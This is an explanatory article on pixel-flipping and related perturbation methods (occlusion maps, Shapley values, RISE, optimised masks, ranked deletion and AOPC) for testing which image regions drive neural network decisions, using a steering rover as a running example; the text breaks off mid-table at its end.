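# Pixel-flipping as a test of which input regions drive a neural network's decisions

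## What flipping a pixel is meant to show

Pixel-flipping is a family of tests that show which parts of an image a neural network's output depends on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples. People can't simply read the weights to find out why the network labelled a particular photograph a dog or steered left at a particular bend. Pixel-flipping looks for the answer by changing something in the image and comparing the network's output before and after the change.

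The simplest pixel-flipping test changes one pixel in one image. For example, a toy vehicle on an indoor track sends a camera frame to a network, which outputs "forward". Someone then turns a single dark pixel at the foot of the track wall white and runs the same network on the altered frame. If the output changes, it depends in some way on that pixel. Repeating this across the frame is meant to show which parts of the input the decision depends on.

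In *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018) trained seven different networks to steer a small physical rover by imitating human drivers, and flipped the pixels of its camera frames. Their set-up is a convenient running example.

### From image to action

A network receives an image as numbers. A colour camera records three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually from 0 to 255. The rover's cropped frames had 130 rows and 320 columns, so each contained 130 × 320 × 3 = 124,800 numbers. Strictly, flipping a pixel means changing each of its values to the opposite extreme, so that values of 128 or more become 0 and lower values become 255. Other experimenters use black, grey, the mean colour, noise or a blur instead. The replacement value is whatever the experimenter substitutes for the original pixel.

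The numbers then pass through layers of simple units. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the work of one unit as

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the values from the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on each connection, $b_j$ is a constant (the bias), and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network compute more than weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

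The last layer of the rover's networks had four units, one each for left, right, forward and backward. Their raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little on its own. The softmax function turns the set of logits $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People usually read the softmax outputs as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that an output of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. The vehicle takes the action with the highest output. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so this is always the action with the highest logit too.

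An invented example shows why the choice between logits and probabilities matters. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for forward, 1.5 for left, 0.5 for right and −2.0 for backward. Softmax gives forward a probability of about 0.76 and left 0.17. If a change to the image lowers the forward logit by two points, forward falls to 0.30, left rises to 0.50, and the vehicle turns. If the forward logit starts at 10 instead, the same two-point drop moves the forward probability only from 0.9997 to 0.998, and the vehicle continues straight. Judged by probability alone, the change seems to have almost no effect. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses logits for this sort of reason, since effects on the probability shrink as the network nears certainty. Practice remains mixed, with *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) scoring each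 change by the drop in the correct class's probability and one of the tests in *Playing the network backward* (2026) recording the logit.

The rover's seven networks covered the main ways of connecting layers. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every number in the layer below. The rover's fully connected network had 64 units in its first layer, so almost eight million weights connected the frame to that layer, and no unit was tied to a particular part of the frame.

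A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights covering perhaps 3 × 3 pixels. It applies each filter at every position in the image, so a filter that responds to a slanted edge will do so wherever the edge lies. Pooling often follows. The most common form keeps only the largest value in each small block, which shrinks the array of filter outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual arrangement as several rounds of convolution and pooling, followed by a few fully connected layers and then softmax.

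A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. For a unit in a first layer of 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is nine pixels. It grows with depth because each later unit draws on several earlier ones. The simplest convolutional network on the rover had two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each followed by pooling over 2 × 2 blocks, so a unit after the second pooling had a receptive field of 10 × 10 pixels. Flipping a pixel outside that block cannot affect the unit through the filters. The fully connected layers that follow combine information from the whole frame.

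Recurrent networks take their input in sequence and carry an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, small learned functions that control how much of the state to keep, overwrite and pass on. Engineers built it for data like text and speech, so to use one on images, Teti's group fed it each frame row by row from the top. Each colour frame became 130 steps of 960 numbers. Teti, Hahn and colleagues compare this to a convolutional filter as wide as the whole image in the journal version of the study, *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors* (2021). A pixel near the top can influence the action only through what remains in the state after the last row.

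### One name, two procedures

Most work of this kind produces a heatmap, an array that scores each pixel or region of one image for its importance to the network's output. Printing the heatmap in colour over the image makes the high scores easy to locate. Any procedure that produces a heatmap is an attribution method. Many of these methods trace the output backwards through the layers without changing the image.

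"Pixel-flipping" can mean a way of making a heatmap. Change one pixel, record how far the output moves, restore the pixel, go on to the next. The recorded movements, laid out in the shape of the image, are the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the general form for a patch $p$:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where $f$ is the output under study, $x$ the image, and $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ the same image with the patch replaced. The result is an occlusion map. For one rover frame, pixel by pixel, it takes 41,600 altered images, each of which differs from the original in a single place.

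The score in that formula is positive if removing the patch lowered the output, meaning the patch had been supporting it, and negative if the patch had been suppressing the output. Squaring the differences, as Teti and his co-authors did, removes the sign, so the map shows only how much the output changed. Grabska-Barwińska calls maps without negative values saliency maps and maps with signed values attribution maps.

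The same name also covers a way of testing an existing heatmap. The experimenter ranks the pixels by their scores from an attribution method, then changes them in that order without restoring any. If the ranking is good, the network's score for its original answer should drop sharply early on. This procedure, ranked deletion, is what the name now usually means in the attribution literature. *Playing the network backward* uses the name this way, as does *MambaLIFT* (2026), which compares the effect of changing the top-ranked pixels first with that of changing the bottom-ranked pixels first.

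A paper that reports "pixel-flipping results" may be reporting either an occlusion map or ranked deletion, which yield different kinds of evidence. An occlusion map measures the effect of each pixel with the rest of the picture intact. Ranked deletion tests an ordering of pixels on images that get steadily more damaged, and it produces no map of its own.

Zeiler and Fergus began the work of mapping which parts of an image affect a classifier by sliding a grey square over photographs and watching how the output changed. In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested their own heatmaps by flipping the pixels of handwritten digits in ranked order, and Samek's group soon extended the test to colour photographs. The 2018 driving study uses the same name as Bach's test, but its procedure is that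 of Zeiler and Fergus with the grey square shrunk to one pixel. The study calls its method novel and "loosely based" on a paper about fooling networks by altering a single pixel. That is an odd basis for a method of explanation, since a pixel that can be altered to fool a network need not have contributed to the network's original decision.

### What "attention" can mean

Teti and colleagues put their 2018 results under the heading "Spatial Distribution of Attention". In the 2021 version they changed the heading to "Pixel importance", though they still referred to information the networks "attended to". The new heading is better because "attention" has at least three meanings here, and the experiment is relevant to only one of them.

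In the loose sense, saying that a network attends to a region means only that its decision depends on that region.

Some networks, however, contain attention layers. An attention layer computes, for each position in the input, a weighted average of information from other positions, and it recalculates the weights for every input. These weights look much like a heatmap when plotted as an image. But a large weight in one layer doesn't establish how much the final output depends on that position, since later layers may discard the information from it. None of the rover's seven networks has an attention layer, so "attention" cannot have had this meaning in the driving study.

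In people and animals, attention is the selective processing of some of what reaches the senses. Psychologists study it through reaction times, eye movements and the things people fail to notice. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares records of human gaze with heatmaps from several kinds of network. The comparison can be informative, but a match would not make the two the same process. A mismatch is not a fault in the heatmap, either. Samek and colleagues warn that a heatmap reflects how the classifier decides and need not agree with human intuition or fall on the object. In their example, part of the evidence that a handwritten digit is a 3 and not an 8 is the blank space on its left, where an 8 would have ink. A good heatmap gives that space a high score, but it would be strange to say the network was looking at it.

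### Sensitivity, use and cause

Even if "attention" means only dependence, "dependence" is itself ambiguous, and people switch between a weak claim and two stronger ones without saying so.

The weak claim is that the output is *sensitive* to a region, meaning that a particular output number changes when that region of a particular image is replaced with a particular value. A flip shows this directly, since everything else in the image is held fixed, and the result is hard to dispute if the code is correct. But the result applies only to that output, image and replacement value, and a different image or value may give a different result.

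A further claim is that the network *uses* the information in the region. A driver can see where the track goes from the foot of the track wall, and we would like to know whether the network uses that information to steer. Turning a pixel there white removes a small part of the wall, but it also adds a bright dot to a dark surface, and the output may have changed because of the dot. If so, the network is sensitive to the change, but not because part of the wall is missing. Grabska-Barwińska points out that removing pixels creates fine, sharp patterns that tend to wreck a network's performance wherever they are in the image.

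The inference can also fail in the other direction. If the left and right walls both show that a bend is coming, covering one may hardly change the output, because the other gives the same information, but covering both may change it sharply. An occlusion map made by covering one wall at a time would then show very little, even though the network was using the walls. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, occlusion measures what a patch adds when everything else is present and ignores all other combinations of patches.

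Looking inside the network does not settle which regions its decision depends on either, because a region can strongly activate an internal feature without being the one that most affects the output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The strongest claim is that the region *caused the behaviour*. For a classifier, the behaviour is the label, and a flip can come quite close to showing this. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian in a picture that also contained a ball, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball". This is more persuasive than a drop in the score would be, because the new label matched the other object in the picture, whereas a network simply disrupted by the grey square might have produced any label.

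The claim is much harder to support for a vehicle. A shift in the logits may not change the action. Even if it does, the change applies to one frame, and the rover's camera took thirty a second, so the next frame may restore the original action before the vehicle's path has changed much. But Teti and colleagues stress that each action alters what the camera records next, and that a small early difference can put the vehicle on a path no human driver took in the training data. They flipped pixels in stored frames, with no vehicle moving in response, so their results cannot show which of these would have happened.

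## Making a map by changing one region at a time

In an occlusion map, the score of region $r$ is $s_r = f(x) - f(x_{r \leftarrow v})$, the output for the original image minus the output for a copy in which the replacement value $v$ fills that region. The experimenter first has to decide how to divide the image into regions.

### Patch size, stride and sign

A region can be a single pixel or a patch of many. Single pixels give the finest map, but each change removes very little. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, expected that removing one pixel from a photograph would not affect a classifier, but found that it had a measurable effect. They still had trouble interpreting which individual pixels counted for a class and which against it. They settled on patches of 10 × 10 pixels, since much larger ones blurred the map. Removing pixels together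 can have effects that removing them separately does not, so the coarser maps were not just averages of the finer ones.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the patch moves from left to right and top to bottom by a fixed step, called the stride. If the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and Zintgraf's group gives each pixel the average score of all the patches that covered it. With 10 × 10 patches and a stride of one, a pixel in the middle of the image gets the average of 100 scores, while a corner pixel gets only one score. This difference makes the map less smooth at its edges, regardless of the network.

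For an image of $H \times W$ pixels, a square patch of side $k$ and a stride of $t$, the number of altered images is

$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{H-k}{t} \right\rfloor + 1\right)\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-k}{t} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

Each one takes a forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output, and the original image takes one more. For the rover's frames of 130 × 320 pixels, the formula gives:

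| Patch | Stride | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 41,600 |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 37,631 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 1,575 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 416 |
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 297 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the stride, and larger patches alone save less than a tenth of the work. At the rover's camera rate of thirty frames a second, the pixel-by-pixel map would take about 23 minutes and the map of 416 separate patches about 14 seconds.

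The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the sign of each difference. In one of Zintgraf's photographs of a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body were evidence against it, probably because the network took the body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". A map of absolute or squared changes would colour face and body alike. Saving the signed map is safer because the experimenter can still take absolute values later, as Grabska-Barwińska notes, whereas discarding the signs is irreversible.

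Squaring the changes is defensible in the driving study because the four softmax outputs always add up to 1. Their signed changes therefore add up to zero, so a plain sum over the four actions would give every pixel a score of zero. The alternative is to make a separate signed map for each action, which would distinguish a pixel that supports turning left from one that opposes it.

Signed maps also depend on whether $f$ is a logit, which measures the evidence for a class, or a probability, which measures that evidence relative to the other classes. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two for a photograph of an elephant, where each of the network's top three classes was a kind of elephant. The three logit maps looked much the same, because the same features are evidence for any kind of elephant. The probability maps differed, and the ears became crucial because they distinguished one kind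 from the others.

### What single changes miss

*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the reasoning behind the occlusion formula: the more a change affects the prediction, the more important the changed features are. But a region can still be important even if changing it has little effect, as two very small functions show.

Take a "network" with two inputs, both equal to 1, and let 0 stand for a missing input. Suppose first that $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, so the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still there, so both inputs score 0. But setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the output depends entirely on the pair. The two track walls work the same way, since either one is enough to show the bend.

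Now suppose that $f = x_1 x_2$. The output is again 1, but setting either input to 0 reduces it to 0. Both scores are therefore 1, and they add up to 2, twice the output. A network behaves like this if it needs two things at once, such as the near and far edges of the track, to work out the vehicle's position.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, looked for redundancy of the first kind in real classifiers. They took a photograph of two zebras and made three copies, one without a zebra's head and two without parts of a body. Five well-known networks classified the original and the copies. Each network's zebra score changed by less than 0.01. AlexNet and Inception-v3 gave 0.9999 every time, and DenseNet's score rose slightly after two of the three removals. An occlusion map made from these differences would suggest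 that a zebra's head is almost irrelevant to recognising the animal.

The softmax may cause part of the problem, because it flattens differences when the network is nearly certain. But Gu and Tresp repeated the test on the logits and found that this did not always fix the problem. Redundancy can also lead to high relevance scores for the wrong regions. In a photograph of a tiger, a method that removed one patch at a time marked the grass as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger barely changed the network's output because the rest of the tiger was still visible, so the small drops from removing background stood out instead.

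Their remedy is to keep one patch, remove all the others, and divide any lost output equally among the removed patches. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ with inputs of 1, 1 and 0, removing any single input leaves the output at 1, so single removals score all three inputs at 0. Keeping only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ also preserves the output, so neither case adds to any score. Keeping only $x_3$ loses the whole output, and the rule splits that loss between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The resulting scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are what one would want.

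However, the rule works here only because of the irrelevant third input. With just the two inputs of the earlier example, each alone preserves the output, so there is no loss to divide and both scores are 0 again. This may matter little in practice, since photographs usually contain many irrelevant patches. A more serious limit is that Gu and Tresp enlarge the patch to fill the network's input, which assumes that the classifier tolerates changes of size and position. They say the method is unsuitable for centred handwritten digits. It would also suit a steering network badly, because an enlarged piece of wall no longer shows where the wall is.

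### Dividing the output with Shapley values

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) also describes the reverse of occlusion, which starts with every input missing and restores one. For the maximum, restoring either input brings back the whole output, so both scores are 1. For the product, restoring one input leaves the output at 0, so both scores are 0. Occlusion gives the opposite scores. It measures an input's effect only when all the others are present, while the reverse test measures it only when all the others are missing.

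The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all the settings in between. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are inputs, and $u(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ inputs in the full set $D$, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

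We can understand the formula by imagining that we start with a blank image and restore the inputs one by one, in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

For the maximum, whichever input comes back first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input is first in half of the orders, so each gets one half. For the product, the first input adds nothing and the second adds everything. Each input is second in half of the orders, so each gets one half again. With all three measures side by side:

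| Output, with both inputs at 1 | Removing one input | Restoring one input | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Both inputs must get a half in each example, because Shapley values meet two conditions. They always add up to the difference between the output with all inputs present and the output with none, which is 1 in both examples, and two inputs that contribute equally in every setting receive equal values. Shapley values also meet two more conditions: an input that never changes the output gets 0, and the values for the sum of two functions are the sums of the separate values. Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four conditions for any number of inputs.

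But the Shapley values in the table are identical for a network that needs only one of its inputs and a network that needs both. The occlusion scores distinguish the two cases, although they are bad at dividing up the output. An occlusion score therefore shows whether covering one wall would put the vehicle off course, which a Shapley value of one half does not. Shapley values are useful for sharing out the output fairly, but they do not replace occlusion scores.

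Shapley values also take far more computation. An occlusion map needs one altered image per region, while the exact Shapley formula needs the output for every subset of regions, $2^d$ in all. Twenty regions require about a million forward passes. The 416 patches of the patch-by-patch rover map would require about $10^{125}$, which no computer could carry out. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample, for example by drawing some of the possible orders of the regions at random. One order over 416 patches takes about 416 passes, so a thousand orders take about ten times as many passes as the pixel-by-pixel occlusion map.

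### Changing many regions together

Several other methods also change inputs in combination, without trying to compute exact Shapley values. Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods, including occlusion and Shapley-based ones, into a framework with three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the network to record, and how to turn the results into a score for each part. The driving study removed information by flipping pixels, recorded the squared change in the outputs, and scored each pixel by the effect of flipping it alone. The experimenters could have varied each of these choices independently. The framework is useful because papers tend to present a method as a single invention, even when it differs from an older one in only one respect.

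**Sliding grey squares.** The method of Zeiler and Fergus removes one square of neighbouring pixels at a time and measures how far the output falls while the rest of the image stays visible. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object, so they concluded that the classifier located it. The drop is good evidence that the object mattered, but the small changes when the square was elsewhere are weaker evidence that the surroundings did not, because several patches of grass or sky may supply the same information and the square covers only some of them at a time.

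**Prediction difference analysis.** Zintgraf's group also slid a patch across the image, but instead of painting it one colour, they filled it with samples from a statistical model of what might plausibly be there, given the pixels around it. They drew ten samples for each patch and averaged the network's output over them. A patch that is easy to predict from its neighbours gets a low score, since the samples resemble the original. The score therefore measures how much the network relies on information in the patch that its immediate surroundings do not provide.

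They also changed the recorded behaviour, from the probability $p$ to the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

$$s_w = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

where $c$ is the class and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the image without patch $w$. This deals with the flattening effect of softmax. If a change lowers the forward logit by two points and leaves the others alone, the score is about 2.9 bits whether forward began at 0.76 or at 0.9997.

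The samples multiply the number of forward passes by ten. With a stride of one, an image of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 460,000 passes, and the reported average time is 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. The method still removes only one patch at a time, so it can miss an important patch when other patches carry the same information. This is the method that marked the grass around Gu and Tresp's tiger.

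**Random masks.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the image at once. They draw a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens some regions and leaves others visible. After thousands of masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

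$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. The score is the network's average output over the masks that left the pixel visible. Petsiuk's group used coarse, smooth masks partly because masks that set each pixel independently at random can disturb a network in ways unrelated to the picture, and partly because there are far too many such masks to sample well.

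A RISE map scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible and a random half of the image is hidden. Because the rest of the image varies, an input gets credit even if another input could replace it. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and each input visible half the time, both inputs score 1. But an irrelevant third input scores ¾, since the output is 1 in three of the four combinations of the other two. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the relevant inputs score ½ and the irrelevant one ¼. Only a region's margin over the background is therefore informative, not its score alone. That margin is ¼ in both examples, so RISE, like the Shapley value, gives the same credit to redundant inputs as to jointly necessary ones.

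RISE needs one forward pass per mask, regardless of the number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. RISE did better than a sliding 64 × 64 square when they deleted or restored pixels in ranked order, but it also used between nine and eighteen times as many forward passes, because the square needed only 441 positions on their images.

RISE is still used because it needs no access to the inside of the network. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, recommends it for that reason and describes its maps as smooth and free of noise. The maps are smooth, but Petsiuk's group published several with obvious background noise. The group attributed the noise partly to sampling too few masks and found it especially in images where objects varied in size.

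**Optimised masks.** With random masks, most of the forward passes go to masks that reveal little. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative mask instead. In their "deletion game", the mask $m$ has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) at every pixel, and the computer looks for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

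where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after deletion and $f_c$ is the score of the class. The first term penalises the amount deleted and the second penalises whatever score survives, so the result is a small deletion that destroys the classification. The "preservation game" looks for a small region that is enough to keep the score high.

The deletion and preservation games distinguish cases that Shapley values treat alike. If either of two inputs is enough, the deletion game has to remove both, while the preservation game keeps only one. If the network needs both, the deletion game removes only one, while the preservation game keeps both. When a game selects one of the two inputs, the choice is arbitrary, so a region outside the mask may matter as much as one inside it.

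The search takes about 300 steps, each using the gradient to determine how to adjust the mask. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals, so despite the paper's title, the method is not black-box in the sense that RISE is. The search is also so free that it can fool the classifier without hiding the object. In one photograph, the mask left a pole standing and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, which worked just as well. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask, penalised abrupt changes in it, shifted it slightly at random during the search, and usually blurred the image where others would paint it one colour.

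On average, boxes drawn around their masks were the smallest that suppressed the score by a given amount. But the highest point of their maps fell on the named object only 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for maps made with a plain sliding square. They had not expected to do well on this test, and a good heatmap need not peak on the object. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", for example, the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They obscured each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. The training images for that class also appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

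In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler search for a small destructive change to a detector they had trained to find harbour seals in aerial photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They divided the image into superpixels (small patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and altered the most important ones step by step until the detector missed the seal. Over 76 test images, masking suppressed the detection in 97% of cases and blurring in only 21%, so the result depended heavily on how the superpixels were altered.

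Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seal's outline and coherent features, not on shortcuts in the surroundings. The masking results do show that detection depends on the seal. But the search changed only superpixels inside or near the box around the animal, so it could not have revealed a dependence on ice or water further away.

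## Testing a heatmap by deleting its highest-ranked pixels

Two attribution methods can give quite different heatmaps for the same network and photograph, and there is no known correct heatmap to compare them with. We can't judge them by eye, because a heatmap that neatly outlines the object may not match what the network relied on. A good heatmap is faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the network's output depends on. Ranked deletion is an attempt to measure faithfulness by how quickly the network's score falls as we delete pixels, starting with the highest-ranked.

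### Flipping handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues introduced the test to check heatmaps from their own attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} R_j$$

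The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. Under this formula a pixel with a value of 0 gets no relevance. That would be a problem if blank paper were coded as 0, because blank areas can be evidence of which digit is shown. Bach's group therefore scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. This suits handwritten digits because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white.

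The network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and recognised 99.2% of digits. Bach's group took the 983 fours and 1,011 threes in the test set, made a heatmap for each, and flipped its pixels in order from highest score to lowest. In one run, they flipped only blank pixels. The average score for the true digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. The highly scored blank pixels were where an eight's closing strokes would go, so flipping them drew those strokes.

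As with Zeiler and Fergus's tennis ball, the change to an eight is better evidence than a falling score alone. But it also shows that flipping a pixel does more than delete its information. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, so multiplying by −1 moves a pixel from one extreme to the other. The experiment shows what happens when blank paper becomes ink, which is slightly different from preventing the network from telling whether the paper is blank.

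Bach's group also tried starting with the pixels whose heatmap scores were closest to zero, and the network's score for the true digit fell only very slowly. In another run, they made heatmaps of the threes for the wrong class, "eight", and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against that class. Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights. The same procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "nine" rose only moderately.

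Bach and colleagues acknowledge that using digits mildly biases the test towards their method, since a network can learn simple shapes well and probably learns something close to what people use. They had also added 10% salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) to the training images. Because the network had been trained on images with isolated wrong pixels, the flips were less likely to change its output merely by looking odd. Networks for photographs don't usually have this advantage.

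The threes also show a flaw in a popular shortcut, which is to judge a heatmap by how well it covers the object. Someone outlines the object, and high scores inside the outline count as hits while those outside count as mistakes. For a three, high scores in the blank space on the left would count as mistakes, although changing that space changed the network's answer. A heatmap that coloured the whole digit evenly would get full marks without showing which strokes distinguish a three from an eight. In photographs, the surroundings can also be evidence, as when bottles suggest a dining table. If a network relies on the bottles, a faithful heatmap has to highlight them, but the outline test would count those highlights as mistakes.

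### Deleting regions of a photograph

A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, and its neighbours usually carry nearly the same information. Samek and colleagues therefore deleted small regions instead. A heatmap puts the regions in order, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, from the highest score to the lowest, and each step damages the image left by the step before:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

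Here $g$ replaces every pixel in a region with a random value. Samek's group called this order "most relevant first". They used separate regions of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and stopped after 100 steps, when 15.7% of the image had been replaced. Because the replacement values were random, they repeated the process ten times for each image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet that contains photographs of objects, and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. That comes to about five million forward passes for each attribution method on each collection.

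To reduce each falling curve to one number, they defined the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all images. For one image, AOPC is the average drop in the score over all steps, including step 0, where the drop is always zero.

Suppose we delete pixels in four steps, following each of two heatmaps of the same image. With heatmap A, the network's score goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 2.8, so the AOPC is 2.8/5 = 0.56. With heatmap B, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The drops are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 1.9/5 = 0.38. Both curves end at 0.1, but the curve for A falls sooner, so A ranks the important regions better.

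Whether heatmap B's AOPC of 0.38 is good depends on how fast the score would fall if regions were deleted in random order. If random deletion gave scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its AOPC would be 0.40, and heatmap B would be slightly worse than random order. The highest possible AOPC here is 0.72, which would require the score to fall to zero at the first step, and this maximum is lower for images that start with a lower score. Samek's group therefore reported each method's AOPC relative to random order.

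Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older ways of tracing the output backwards. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal back through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then sensitivity analysis. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than random order, but with the same network on MIT Places it did better than random, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's training on MIT Places, which may make its gradients unreliable on pictures from elsewhere.

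All five members of Samek's group had also worked on LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour it, because LRP's rule about preserving the total is unrelated to deletion and they kept the settings from the earlier work without tuning them. Their argument seems fair, but the comparison puts sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage, because that method measures responses to tiny changes, whereas the test overwrites whole regions. A sensitivity map with a low AOPC is a poor guide to which regions the answer depends on, but it may still be accurate about the effects of tiny changes.

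Samek's group also argued that LRP's heatmaps compress to smaller files and so contain less noise. LRP's files were consistently smaller, averaging about 154 kilobytes, against 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity analysis. But a small file doesn't show that a heatmap is informative, since a blank one would compress even further.

AOPC also depends on the network. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, Samek and colleagues found that AOPC and the network's accuracy tended to rise and fall together during training. They saw AOPC as a possible way to judge networks without labelled images. The dependence also means that a difference in AOPC between two networks can't be attributed to their heatmaps alone.

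### Reversing the order and putting pixels back

Deleting the most relevant regions first tests only the top of the ranking, particularly if the test stops at 15.7% of the image. Deleting the least relevant regions first tests the ranking from the bottom. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's score should stay high until the important regions are deleted, then collapse. In a signed heatmap, however, the lowest relevance values belong to regions that count against the answer, so deleting those regions may raise the network's score. Bach's group avoided this problem by sorting regions by how far their relevance values were from zero.

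Petsiuk's group, which developed RISE, used two scores that have since become standard. The deletion score is the area under the curve as pixels are removed, most important first, until none are left, so lower is better. If we take the area as the average of the five scores in the example above, heatmap A gets 0.34 and heatmap B gets 0.52, each equal to 0.9 minus the heatmap's AOPC. The insertion score is the area under the curve when we start with a blank or blurred image and restore pixels, most important first. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's original answer should return quickly, so a larger area is better.

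Insertion produces the same images as least-relevant-first deletion, in reverse order, as long as both use the same replacement values. For example, deleting all but the top ten regions of an image gives the same result as restoring those ten to a blank image. The two curves are therefore mirror images with equal areas under them.

Insertion and ordinary deletion, however, can disagree, and the two small functions from the previous section show why. Add an irrelevant third input, $x_3$, to each. One heatmap correctly ranks it last, in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$. Another wrongly ranks it above $x_2$. Averaging the outputs over all the steps, including the start, gives:

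| Output | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
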